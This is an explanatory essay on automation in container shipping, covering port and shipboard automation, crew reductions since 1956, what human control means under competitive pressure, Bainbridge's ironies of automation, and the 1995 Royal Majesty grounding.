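# Automation in container shipping, and what competition does to human control of it

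## What is automated in container shipping and what is not

Container shipping moves goods in standard-size steel boxes that ships, trains and trucks can carry in turn without anyone unpacking them. The industry measures volume in twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU), and a forty-foot box counts as two. The largest ships hold more than 20,000 TEU. Loading and unloading that many boxes in the right order takes a great deal of calculation and heavy machinery, and the calculation is much more automated than the machinery.

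Process automation means software and sensors that plan, track or record container movements without moving the containers. Equipment automation means cranes and vehicles that move containers with no driver aboard, under software or remote control. This distinction follows *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office to Congress, and it fits ports better than ships. On ships, automation mostly means devices that hold a course, display a chart or monitor an engine, plus, in a few recent cases, software that steers around other vessels.

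### One container's journey

Suppose a factory in China sells a forty-foot container of furniture to a retailer in California. The factory or its agent asks a shipping line for space on a particular sailing, usually through a website or an electronic message. The line's software checks the request against the space left and can confirm an ordinary booking without human help. Staff handle the more difficult bookings, such as those for dangerous goods.

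A planner ashore then uses software to choose the box's slot on the ship. Heavy boxes should sit low, boxes for the first port should not lie under boxes for the second, and certain cargoes must stay apart. The ship's officers check the plan before sailing because their safety depends on the ship's stability.

The shipping line's managers settled the ports of call and the timetable long before the voyage. Weather-routeing services calculate a course across the Pacific that avoids the worst conditions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets rules for ships, recommended this practice in 1983, but the calculated course is only advice to the master. *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* (2025), guidance from the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency, states that SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, requires every ship to have a passage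 plan and forbids anyone from compromising the master's discretion.

An autopilot holds the ship on its heading for most of the crossing. The watchkeeper, the officer in charge of navigation at that hour, chooses the heading, looks out for traffic and decides when to turn. A qualified helmsman must be available to take the wheel in hazardous waters. In the engine room, sensors and control systems monitor the engine and raise an alarm when a reading is abnormal, and an engineer decides how to respond. An executive at Kongsberg, the Norwegian company that makes much of the equipment for remotely supervised ships, says the chief engineer's job already involves a lot of monitoring.

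In California, a ship-to-shore crane lifts the container off the ship. At most terminals, the crane's driver sits in a cab and places each container by eye. Software called the terminal operating system has already assigned the container a place in the yard and a machine to carry it there. A driver takes it to the stack, or, at an automated terminal, a crane with nobody aboard does the stacking. A remote operator sometimes guides the last few inches when that crane loads a container onto a truck. When the driver of the retailer's truck leaves with the container, cameras at the gate read the container's number, a radio tag identifies the truck, and a clerk in an office checks the result.

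In the port yard, software usually picks the move and a person carries it out, whereas on a ship's bridge a person picks the course and a machine follows it. Both arrangements are automated, which is one reason general statements about automation in shipping are easy to get wrong.

### How far each kind has spread

GAO looked at the ten largest US container ports and ten foreign ports chosen from the world's 21 busiest. As of June 2023, all twenty used process automation somewhere. Four of the American ports and nine of the foreign ones used automated cargo-handling equipment. These figures slightly overstate automation, because GAO counted a port if even one of its terminals had the technology. Only two of Long Beach's five container terminals, for example, had adopted four or more of the kinds of automation that GAO examined. The foreign ports were also very large, which matters because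 one person GAO interviewed said that a return on the investment requires traffic of at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU. Most US container ports handle less than that.

A count of terminals worldwide gives a much lower figure. Port Economics Management's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*, an online inventory that accompanies a textbook on ports, lists 77 fully or partially automated terminals among about 850 of relevant size, or 9.0%. They are larger than average and cover 14.7% of total terminal area. Another version lists 76, and both carry a warning that the list is probably incomplete.

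Of the 76 terminals the inventory counts as automated, 50 have automatic stacking cranes in the yard but still use people to drive the vehicles between quay and stack. In the other 26, about 3% of the world's main terminals, the vehicles are driverless too, but only some have ship-to-shore cranes that work automatically or by remote control. This last group is small, but Port Economics Management's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface* identifies it as the fastest-growing since 2021.

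The number of automated terminals rose by more than 60% between mid-2018 and 2025, but their reported share barely changed because the later inventory lists more terminals. In *The geography of port terminal automation*, Rodrigue counted 47 automated terminals in mid-2018 and gave their share as 8.8%, which implies a total of roughly 530. The 9.0% share for 2025 is based on a list of 850. The operators GAO interviewed disagreed about whether automated terminals perform better than manual ones.

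The law is the main guide to how many ships carry each navigation aid. SOLAS requires an autopilot, which it calls a heading control system, only on ships of 10,000 gross tonnage and above, but the UK agency notes that most smaller ships use one anyway. No ship has to carry the more capable track control system, which follows a whole planned route by satellite position. ECDIS (Electronic Chart Display and Information System), a computer chart, spread because regulations required it. According to IMO's *Electronic Nautical Charts (ENC) and Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)*, new cargo ships of 3,000 gross tonnage and upwards must have it if they sail internationally. Older ships had to add it on a timetable that ran from July 2012 to July 2018, although *ECDIS Mandate*, by the electronic chart supplier PRIMAR, notes that existing cargo ships under 10,000 gross tonnage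 were exempt. Ocean-going container ships are nearly always well above these limits.

### Ships without a crew, or with a smaller one

In May 2026, the IMO described the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as "currently limited" but gave no count (IMO, 2026). Individual projects give a better idea.

Japan has gone furthest with cargo. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) reports that four ships passed government inspection as autonomous vessels between December 2025 and March 2026. Two of them, Genbu and Mikage, are coastal container ships. The foundation, which pays for most of the programme, rates them at "Level 4", a grade borrowed from cars, which means the ship can navigate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. In a later article, *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial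 Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026), the foundation uses a stronger phrase, "fully crewless operations".

That wording is misleading. The shipping group NYK, a leading participant, says in its *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026) that the certificate lets a ship operate autonomously with its own crew aboard but without the system's developers. The project's director describes the concept as an unmanned bridge on a ship that still carries people, who can step in when traffic is heavy or the system becomes unstable. The saving comes from a smaller crew. A coastal cargo ship of 749 gross tons or more normally needs six people for the navigation watch, working in three shifts of two. If the system replaces one person in each shift, the ship needs only three.

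Norway's best-known case is similar. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports that three cargo ships now sail without a chief engineer aboard, because one chief engineer oversees all three from a remote operations centre ashore. The ships are the electric container ship Yara Birkeland and two electric barges, Marit and Therese. Marit's designers intended it to cross the Oslofjord with no one aboard, but it still carries two people pending final approval. Yara Birkeland started with a crew of five and had three by 2024, and Kongsberg said the law was the reason people were still on the bridge.

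Remote control is more common on Europe's inland waterways. The Belgian company Seafar has equipped more than 55 vessels for operation from shore and logged over 25,000 hours, according to *Beyond Technology* (Kia, 2026), a presentation by the company's own project manager. Vessels equipped this way may still carry a crew. Transport Journal reports that HGK Shipping has a permit to run a hazardous-goods vessel in Flanders by remote control with one shipmaster and one sailor aboard, where the rules had required two shipmasters.

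Commercial vessels that go to sea with nobody aboard tend to be small and to carry no cargo. Reach Remote 1 and 2, each 24 metres long, survey the seabed for energy companies off Norway and Australia, and Kongsberg has orders for two more. Cargo ships that can cross an ocean without a crew are still a distant prospect. Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, calls them a longer-term challenge, both technically and for regulators. As of June 2026, a group of Korean companies and the American classification society ABS had only agreed to study an ore carrier bridge that could be left empty during low-risk stretches of open ocean (MarineLink, *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge*, 2026).

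| Kind of automation | Extent | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process automation in ports | 10 of the 10 largest US ports; 10 of 10 selected foreign ports | June 2023 | GAO |
| Automated cargo-handling equipment, by port | 4 of the 10 largest US ports; 9 of 10 selected foreign ports | June 2023 | GAO |
| Automated cargo-handling equipment, by terminal | 77 of about 850 worldwide (9.0%; 14.7% of area) | 2025 | Port Economics Management |
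| Autopilot | Compulsory from 10,000 gross tonnage; usual on smaller ships | 2025 | *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* |
| ECDIS | Compulsory on new cargo ships from 3,000 gross tonnage on international voyages; older ships phased in by size | 2012 to 2018 | IMO |
| Autonomous navigation with crew aboard, Japan | 4 ships, 2 of them container ships | March 2026 | The Nippon Foundation |
| Chief engineer ashore, other crew aboard, Norway | 3 cargo ships | June 2026 | SINTEF |
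| Inland vessels with Seafar's remote-control equipment | More than 55 | April 2026 | Kia |
| Reach Remote survey vessels, nobody aboard | 2 in service, 2 on order | 2026 | Kongsberg |

Planning software and steering and charting aids are nearly universal in container shipping, though people in the industry sometimes say the same of automation in general. Automated cranes and terminal vehicles are not nearly universal, and crewless ships are far from it. The evidence for near-universal use is weakest for planning software at small ports, which GAO did not examine. PortEconomics, a group of port researchers, claims only that simple information technology is "already present in many terminals".

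### What it means for a person to be in control

Almost every system described so far involves a person, but what that person can do varies a good deal.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person decides or approves. A common example is the terminal gate, where cameras and radio tags capture the details of the truck and container, and a clerk verifies them by hand. The clerk controls the decision as long as the truck cannot pass before this check is done.

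Under supervisory control the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The Norwegian chief engineer ashore works in this way. The machinery on three ships runs without waiting for permission, and the engineer responds when something looks wrong. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes the first shift on which one person in the centre watched all three, in a trial that began in February 2026. That person relied on talking to the crews on the bridges as well as on the screens. (Plain remote control is something else again. An operator who steers a barge from Antwerp by joystick still makes every movement, only from a different chair.)

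Responsibility is nominal when a person is answerable for a system but lacks the time, information or means to control it. The IMO's new code for autonomous ships keeps the master responsible for the ship at all times, even when the master is not on board. This responsibility need not be nominal, because a master ashore with one ship, good cameras and a reliable connection may have as much control as one on the bridge. But if the connection fails, the master is still answerable for a ship that nobody ashore can see or steer. Kongsberg reports that gulls nesting on the satellite antennas of Reach Remote 1 occasionally interrupted its connection.

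The formal arrangement does not determine which of these a person really has. One terminal operator told GAO that its gate clerks used to deal with nearly 5,000 trucks a day. Over a ten-hour day, that would be about one truck every seven seconds. A clerk would formally be in the loop whether ten clerks shared the work, with more than a minute for each truck, or two did, with about fourteen seconds.

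### The two claims about competition

In what follows, competitive pressure means that a rival offers lower cost, faster service or more capacity. The definition is narrow because companies also automate for other reasons. The Japanese programme's sponsors talk mainly about an ageing workforce and a shortage of seafarers, which would be a problem for a shipowner even without rivals. Seafar presents smaller crews both as an answer to the shortage and as a way to cut costs and compete. In the management consultancy Roland Berger's *Autonomous shipping industry survey 2025*, 29% of commercial respondents named crew reduction as the main benefit of automation, ahead of safety at 24% and fuel efficiency at 22%. These figures are evidence of what companies hope to gain from automation, but not of what happens to companies that hold back.

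According to the claim that manual operation loses business, a terminal or shipping line that keeps people doing work machines could do will lose cargo or profit to rivals that automate. If this is true, cargo should move from manual terminals to automated ones nearby, and owners who stay manual should shrink or eventually automate. About nine in ten of the world's main terminals have no automated cranes or vehicles and are still in business, which casts doubt on the claim in its general form but does not refute it. Automation may be profitable only at the largest ports, or the losses may take longer to appear.

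The other claim is that competition gradually makes human control nominal. On this view, a person stays because a law or labour contract requires it or customers expect it, but each round of cost-cutting gives that person more machines to watch and less time for each. Testing this requires evidence of how many machines each person supervises, how long they have to react and whether they can still take over, not just a count of the people who remain. The evidence must also separate the effect of competition from the effects of regulators, unions and a shortage of crew.

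## Standard boxes, unattended engine rooms and smaller crews, 1956 to 1990

Container shipping cut much of its labour long before driverless cranes existed. Between 1956 and 1990, cranes replaced the gangs who carried cargo by hand in ports, and shipowners cut the crew of a typical cargo ship by half or more. Both changes happened under competition, so they are an early test of how competition affects people who keep working in the old way.

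### Why a standard box suited machines and loose cargo did not

In 1954 the US National Academy of Sciences studied an ordinary freighter, the Warrior, on a voyage from New York to Germany. The ship carried 5,015 tons of cargo in 194,582 separate pieces. The Progressive Policy Institute's *World shipping container capacity has grown six fold since 2000* lists, among other items, 74,908 cases, 24,036 bags, 815 barrels, 53 wheeled vehicles and 1,525 packages of undetermined type. The average piece weighed about 25 kilograms.

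An essay in The New York Review of Books on Marc Levinson's history *The Box* describes how such cargo moved. A gang on the quay bundled the pieces onto pallets, and the ship's lifting gear lowered the pallets into the hold. There a second gang unpacked them and stowed each item where it would not shift in a storm. Machines could do little of this work because a grab that lifts barrels is no use for sacks, and somebody had to look at each piece and decide where it would fit.

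A standard container removes most of those decisions. Containers of the same length have the same outside dimensions, so a slot that fits one fits them all. Each has a steel fitting at every corner, always in the same position, and the crane's lifting frame locks into the upper four. The crane then repeats the same motion (up, across, down) whatever is inside. The same fittings lock a container to the one beneath it. Every container also has its own number, which is needed for planning software but not for operating the crane. The number identifies the container without anyone having to open the doors. It has four letters and seven digits, and the last digit is calculated from the other characters so that most misreadings can be caught.

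Agreeing on a standard container size took years. The trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent the first container ship, the converted tanker Ideal-X, from Newark to Houston in April 1956 with 58 containers aboard. His early ships used 35-foot boxes, the longest allowed on US highways. Competing lines chose 17, 24 or 40 feet, so their boxes did not fit each other's ships. According to *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015), US regulators settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet in 1961 and refused construction subsidies to container ships designed for any other size. The International Organization for Standardization adopted the same lengths in 1964, and a full set of standards, including the corner fittings, followed by 1970.

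Containers mechanized cargo handling but did not automate it. The first crane built to handle them, in 1959, could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, but a driver still operated it.

### How much cheaper it was

The best-known figures from the period are that loose cargo cost $5.83 a ton to load and cargo on the Ideal-X cost 15.8 cents a ton, a saving of 97%. These figures are not very firm, because McLean calculated them himself after the first voyage and used them to promote the container, as Levinson explains in BackStory's *Inside the Box*. They also cover only loading, which was one part of the cost of a journey.

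A 1964 estimate, cited by Bernhofen and colleagues, divides the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, in France, into 48.7% for the ports, 24.4% for the ocean voyage and the rest for land transport. If containers had cut the port costs by 97% and changed nothing else, the whole journey would have cost about 47% less. Nobody can check this saving against actual prices, because there are no reliable figures for comparable freight rates before and after containers.

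Better evidence comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which reviewed the first five years of containers in Britain and western Europe. By McKinsey's estimate, dock labour productivity rose from 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 to 30 tons in 1970/71. The journey time from Europe to Australia fell from 70 days to 34.

Accounts of how long ships used to spend in port vary. According to the New York Review of Books, a typical transatlantic freighter spent as much time in port as at sea, while Bernhofen and colleagues say ships often spent two-thirds of their productive time in port. Both figures are rules of thumb. Single voyages also suggest that port stays used to be long. The Warrior took four days to unload and the Ideal-X took eight hours to load, but the Ideal-X was carrying far less cargo.

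Ports that kept handling loose cargo lost their trade. By 1970 the New York docks handled one-fiftieth of the tonnage they had moved in 1960, and the trade had gone across the harbour to New Jersey. Oakland took most of San Francisco's trade. *To Understand Automation’s Impacts, Consider the History of Ports* (Morris, 2017) cites experts who put the job losses in some city ports at close to 90% of dockworkers within 15 years. From 1960, dockworkers' unions negotiated contracts over the new machinery.

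The old piers' loss of trade to container ports is the best historical evidence for the claim that manual operation loses business, but it is a weaker guide to driverless cranes than it seems. The container ports were far more productive, and the old piers had no room to stack thousands of containers, so their owners could not simply copy them. If one modern terminal has crane drivers and another does not, the gap in productivity may be smaller, and the terminal with drivers may be able to copy the other.

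### The unattended engine room

On an American steamship of the early 1960s, engineers, boiler attendants and oilers watched the machinery round the clock, working four hours on and eight off. *Crew Size and Maritime Safety*, a 1990 study by the US National Research Council, describes how owners removed them in stages. From 1964, automatic boiler controls replaced three boiler attendants. In the early 1970s, central controls replaced the oilers, leaving one engineer on each watch. Diesel engines, which were easier to automate than steam plant, then allowed that engineer to leave the engine room for long periods. Regulators call such an engine room a periodically unattended machinery space.

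Suppose the pressure of the main engine's lubricating oil starts to fall at three in the morning. A sensor on the oil line sends the reading to the control system. When the pressure drops below a set limit, the system starts a standby pump and sounds an alarm, and a light on a panel shows which reading is out of range. Under the New Zealand Gazette's *Maritime Safety Regulations* (1989), the alarm continues until somebody accepts it, and the light stays on until somebody corrects the fault.

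The alarm also sounds in the engineers' accommodation and wakes the engineer on call, who goes below to look for the cause. A US rule reproduced by CustomsMobile adds a second alarm to summon help if nobody acknowledges the first in the time an engineer needs to get there. If the pressure keeps falling, a separate safety system stops the engine automatically.

Fire was an obvious worry in an unattended engine room. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) called for a fire alarm that would alert both the bridge and a responsible engineer officer. Detailed international rules on unattended engine rooms took effect on 1 September 1984, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. Canada's *Remote Control and Monitoring Systems in Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces*, on the Justice Laws Website, sets out the general principle that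 the automatic arrangement must be as safe as engineers standing a continuous watch.

This is supervisory control, in which the engineer has a real part. Most faults either develop slowly enough for an engineer to respond in time or are simple enough for a shutdown to contain. A shutdown can itself be dangerous, because a ship that loses its engine in a narrow channel may run aground. Much depends on the alarms. As recently as January 2026, according to Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards*, a professional body for marine engineers was asking the IMO to set performance standards for engine-room alarms separate from those for the bridge.

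### From 45 people to 21, or 11

The unattended engine room mainly freed engineers from standing watch so that they could do maintenance, which let owners reorganise the whole crew. It directly saved fewer jobs than one might expect. The table gives typical figures. The figure for the Warrior's crew comes from the Progressive Policy Institute, and the others come from the National Academies Press study.

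| Ship | Period | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| The freighter Warrior | 1954 | 44 |
| US steamship | 1960s | 45 |
| Japanese standard crew, first stage | 1983 | 18 |
| Japanese standard crew, second stage | 1986 | 16 |
| German "Ship of the Future", German crewing scale | 1980s | 14 |
| The same design under the US flag | 1980s | 21 |
| Japanese "Pioneer" ships | from 1987 | 11 |

Much of the reduction in crew size had little to do with automation. Containers freed crews from handling cargo and maintaining the ship's cargo gear. Better paint needed less chipping. Microwave ovens and prepackaged meals helped cut the catering staff from eight to four on the American ships in the comparison. Many owners also dropped the relief helmsman from the bridge watch once they had put a toilet and drinking water on the same deck as the wheelhouse.

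Japan and West Germany went further than the United States because they abolished the division between deck and engine crews. The German line Hapag-Lloyd ran four ships for 18 months with 18 people each, seven of them trained for both kinds of work. In 1984 the German government changed its rules to allow a crew of 19 on even the largest ships. Japan tested each smaller crew size at sea before making it law, and 145 ships were sailing with 18 people by April 1985.

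American law still required separate departments and three watches, even though most engine-room staff no longer stood watches. American President Lines bought European-built container ships designed for a crew of 11 and sailed them with 21, because of US law and the company's labour contracts. For that decade at least, crew size depended as much on law and bargaining as on what the equipment could do.

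### Price, flags and the legal minimum

A customer with a sealed standard box has little reason to care which ship carries it as long as it arrives on time, so shipping lines competed largely on price. On many routes, groups of lines known as conferences limited price competition by agreeing on common rates, though outsiders could undercut them. A line that spent less on crew could charge less or keep the difference.

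European owners made their first big postwar reductions in crew because they could not find enough seafarers during the expansion of the 1960s and early 1970s, not because of competition. Cost became the main motive in the 1980s, when world shipping was in a slump.

An owner could also save money by changing the ship's flag. The flag state, the country where a ship is registered, sets the rules on its crew and need not be the country where the owner's business is based. Open registers accept ships from foreign owners and let them hire cheaper crews from abroad. Registers earn fees from the ships they attract, while governments that lose ships also lose jobs and influence. Some traditional maritime countries responded by opening second registers with looser rules than their main ones. Norway did so in 1987 and Denmark in 1988.

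Safe manning is the minimum crew that the flag state requires a ship to carry. IMO's *Principles of Safe Manning* (1981) urged governments to issue every sea-going ship with a document stating that minimum. IMO has revised the principles since, most recently in 2011, but has never specified a crew size. The Nautical Institute's *A Rough Guide to interpreting the Principles of Safe Manning* says there is no mathematical formula for calculating one from the guidelines. IMO's *Report of the Correspondence Group* compared national methods, found none that could be used everywhere, and relied instead on the judgement of experienced people in the company and the flag administration.

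In practice the owner makes the first proposal. Isle of Man Ship Registry's *Minimum Safe Manning Requirements* (2023) describes a typical procedure: the company applies, and the registry, if satisfied, issues a document valid for up to five years. The flag state can lower the minimum, usually at an owner's request, and the owner can register the ship elsewhere if it refuses. The countries the ship visits are a weak check. The National Academies Press study found that the US Coast Guard had to accept foreign ships with crews that would have been illegal under the American flag, unless the ships clearly broke their own flag's rules.

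The legal minimum crew also came to matter more. Union contracts had often required American ships to carry up to twice that number, but from the late 1960s new contracts began to require only the minimum, and it became the normal crew size.

### What a smaller crew is worth per container

How much a smaller crew helps an owner undercut a rival depends on the saving per container space. If a smaller crew saved $3,000 a day, to take an illustrative figure, the daily saving per space would be $3,000 divided by the ship's capacity.

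| Ship's capacity | Saving per TEU of capacity, per day |
|---|---|
| 120 TEU | $25 |
| 1,000 TEU | $3 |
| 20,000 TEU | $0.15 |

The smallest of these is about the size of the Yara Birkeland, the Norwegian ship whose chief engineer works ashore. The middle one was about average for container ships in 1990. Longer voyages on the larger ships only narrow the gap. A two-day coastal trip on the small ship would save $50 per TEU, while a fifteen-day ocean crossing on the largest would save $2.25. If the ships sail half empty, the saving per TEU carried doubles.

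The numbers differ so much because crew size hardly increases with ship size. The Ever Alot, which entered service in 2022, has room for 24,004 TEU and needs a crew of 25.

Cutting the crew saves either owner about $1.1 million a year, which either may think worth having. But if the owner of the large ship keeps the extra people, its costs are only 15 cents per TEU a day higher than a rival's, and a slightly better fuel price could make up the difference. For the owner of the small ship the difference is $25 per TEU a day, and that owner may be competing with trucks as well. Competitive pressure to cut crew should therefore be strongest on small coastal ships.

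Later data fit this fairly well. Winchester, Sampson and Shelly (2006), in *An Analysis of Crewing Levels*, collected crew lists from 3,969 ships that called at ports around the world in March 2003. These are the average crews of the dry cargo ships, a group that includes more than container ships:

| Gross tonnage | National register | Open register | Second register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,999 | 11.0 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
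| 3,000–4,999 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 10.2 |
| 5,000–9,999 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| 10,000–19,999 | 22.0 | 20.6 | 19.9 |
| 20,000–49,999 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 21.0 |

Among the smallest ships, those on second registers carried about four fewer people than those on national registers. Above 20,000 gross tonnage, the differences in total crew were not statistically significant. Only 32 of the smallest ships were on second registers, and they may have worked different routes from the others, so the register may not explain the whole gap.

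Ships on open registers did not always have smaller crews. Among tankers of 5,000 to 9,999 gross tonnage, those on open registers averaged 19.1 people, against 15.9 on national registers. Winchester and colleagues suggest that tanker owners used cheaper foreign labour to carry larger crews because safety mattered more in their trade.

The arithmetic also doesn't explain everything that happened before 1990, when Germany and Japan cut crews on large ocean-going ships too. They cut well over one or two posts, and the average ship was much smaller than today's largest ships, so the saving per container was larger.

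### Did smaller crews make ships less safe?

Accident rates fell while crews were being cut, and this is the usual reply to worries about the cuts. The National Academies Press study reports that the share of the world's commercial ships lost each year fell from about 0.65% in 1970 to 0.32% in 1988. Measured by tonnage, losses fell less, from about 0.35% to 0.28%. Injuries on American ocean-going ships fell from about 0.45 to 0.25 per seafarer a year over nearly the same period.

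Ships also gained better navigation equipment in those years, tankers had to fill their tanks with inert gas to prevent explosions, and governments inspected more closely. Containers took crews away from dangerous cargo work. The International Chamber of Shipping points out that most "losses" are damaged ships that insurers judge too expensive to repair, so the loss figures depend on money as well as seamanship.

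The committee could not isolate the effect of crew size. None of the main accident databases recorded crew size in a form that researchers could search, and more than a quarter of the original Coast Guard reports omitted it. The committee's best comparison came from one company that had cut the crews of 16 container ships from 34 to 21. Injuries per person were virtually the same in the three years before the change and the three years after, so with fewer people aboard, injuries per ship fell by about 38%. But injuries on 16 ships are weak evidence about rare disasters such as collisions or engine-room fires, when a small crew may have too few people to respond.

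Smaller crews probably did not cause a large rise in accidents, because such a rise should have been visible in the figures despite the general improvement in safety. The figures do not show whether ships would have become even safer with more people aboard.

Fatigue is the most obvious way a small crew could cause an accident, but the records of the time were poor at showing it. Operators and unions both told the committee they worried about fatigue, yet Coast Guard reports rarely mentioned it. A 1996 analysis of 179 Coast Guard reports, cited by Winchester and colleagues, found that fatigue had contributed to 16% of critical ship accidents and 33% of personal injuries.

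The tanker Exxon Valdez had a crew of 20 when it ran aground in Alaska in 1989. According to Professional Mariner's *Greater workload means ships need to have more crew*, the Coast Guard had approved cutting three posts three years earlier, and Exxon was aiming for crews of 16 on its new tankers. Federal investigators listed a tired and undersized crew among the probable causes.

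## Ship's officers become monitors of automatic systems, 1983 to 2021

Work also changed for the officers who stayed aboard after the crew cuts of the 1970s and 1980s. An officer on watch used to fix the ship's position from landmarks, stars or radio signals, mark it on a paper chart and tell a helmsman where to steer. By the mid-1990s a receiver could get the position from satellites, and an autopilot could follow a whole planned route. On a quiet night the officer's main job was to check that the equipment was working correctly.

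### Why watching a machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why monitoring an automatic system is harder than it looks. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Designers often automate because they think people are unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

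Operators need practice to take over from an automatic system, and automation deprives them of it. A skilled plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. A skilled operator who only watches for months becomes more like the novice. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the plant fades in the same way. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

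An operator who has not been controlling the plant also lacks a picture of its current state. In manually run plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a sudden emergency leaves no time for this.

Monitoring also goes badly because people's attention declines when little changes. In an experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report the rare double steps. They missed more of them as time went on. Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the finding that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. A ship's watch commonly lasts four hours, although an officer has other things to look at and do.

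An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer was given the job because it makes decisions faster and weighs more factors than a person, the person cannot check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

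Bainbridge suggested that a plant should shut itself down where stopping is cheap and simple. Otherwise, operators should run it by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators rarely get to practise on the real system.

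Not all of this applies to a ship in open water, where an officer may have hours rather than seconds to notice an error. Manual skill matters less there than monitoring does. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) also criticizes specialists in Bainbridge's field for tending to treat variation in how people work as a fault to be removed. It argues that most of the field's remedies work only because people adapt. Bainbridge might have agreed with much of that, since she wanted operators to have more to do.

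### The Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The next evening it ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began less than an hour after departure, when the cable connecting the satellite positioning (GPS) receiver to its antenna separated at the antenna. The cable lay unprotected on the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it.

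The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed, without allowing for sideways drift from wind or current. It signalled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm, and displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. It could be connected to a louder external alarm, but nobody had fitted one.

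The autopilot came from a different manufacturer and treated the estimates as satellite positions. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check for this. Its designers had expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blanks or stop sending, and nobody had told them that this one could switch to dead reckoning. This fits another of Bainbridge's points, that designers make errors too.

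An east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship steadily off its route. The NTSB says the error went undetected for more than 34 hours, counting from the ship's departure. The grounding came about 33 and a half hours after the first interruption in the ship's automatic log. The error grew by about half a mile an hour on average, which would be easy to miss from one hour to the next but not after a day.

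The crew had several ways to find it:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Letters on the GPS screen | All the watch officers knew what they meant; none noticed them |
| Autopilot's position alarm | Stayed silent |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | Officers copied them from the same GPS receiver |
| Loran-C, a separate radio positioning system | The second officer, on watch at the grounding, never compared it with the GPS |
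| Depth alarm | Set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
| First buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer accepted a radar echo in the expected place without seeing the buoy |
| Second buoy | The second officer did not see it but told the master he had |
| Lookouts' reports of unexpected lights and, later, discoloured water ahead | The second officer acknowledged them and took no action |

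The position alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate and sounded if they were more than 200 metres apart. Once the GPS receiver was estimating too, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed all the way to the shoal. The hourly plotting, which is close to Bainbridge's example of the log, had a similar flaw. The master required it as a check on the automatic system, but it only involved copying that system's position onto paper.

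The chief officer testified that he compared the two positioning systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the day of the grounding and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing them. The Loran-C was correct at the site of the grounding and showed no sign of having failed earlier, so the two positions should have been many miles apart by then. The radar echo probably came from a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the traffic lanes, which happened to appear when and where the chief officer expected the right one.

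### Why the officers trusted it

The officers had seen the GPS fail before. When something blocked the signal, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the autopilot's alarm sounded, so they had reason to think that a failure would be obvious. The letters on the receiver were the primary warning and the alarm was the backup, but the crew had come to rely on the backup alone. The NTSB calls this a "primary/backup inversion", a term from a 1980 paper on cockpit automation by Wiener and Curry. Its investigators saw the same pattern in the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet near Detroit. The pilots apparently relied on a warning system to tell them if the wing flaps were wrong for take-off, instead of checking the flaps themselves.

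The investigators cite experiments published in 1982 and 1993 that had also found people to be poor monitors of automated systems. Other research suggested that people making a diagnosis give too much weight to whatever is most conspicuous, and on this bridge that was a detailed map showing the ship exactly on its route. The GPS had also worked well for more than three years. These explanations fit the officers' testimony, though nobody can know how much each mattered that night.

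The second officer, who misled the master about the buoy, had been with the company for six weeks. He was introduced to the bridge equipment during three weeks of on-the-job training, with no classroom or simulator course and no exam, and no international rule required more. His conduct explains why the ship was not saved in the last two hours, but the other two watch officers and the master had also missed the error since the previous afternoon. The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance on automation first among the probable causes, followed by poor training, poor design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act.

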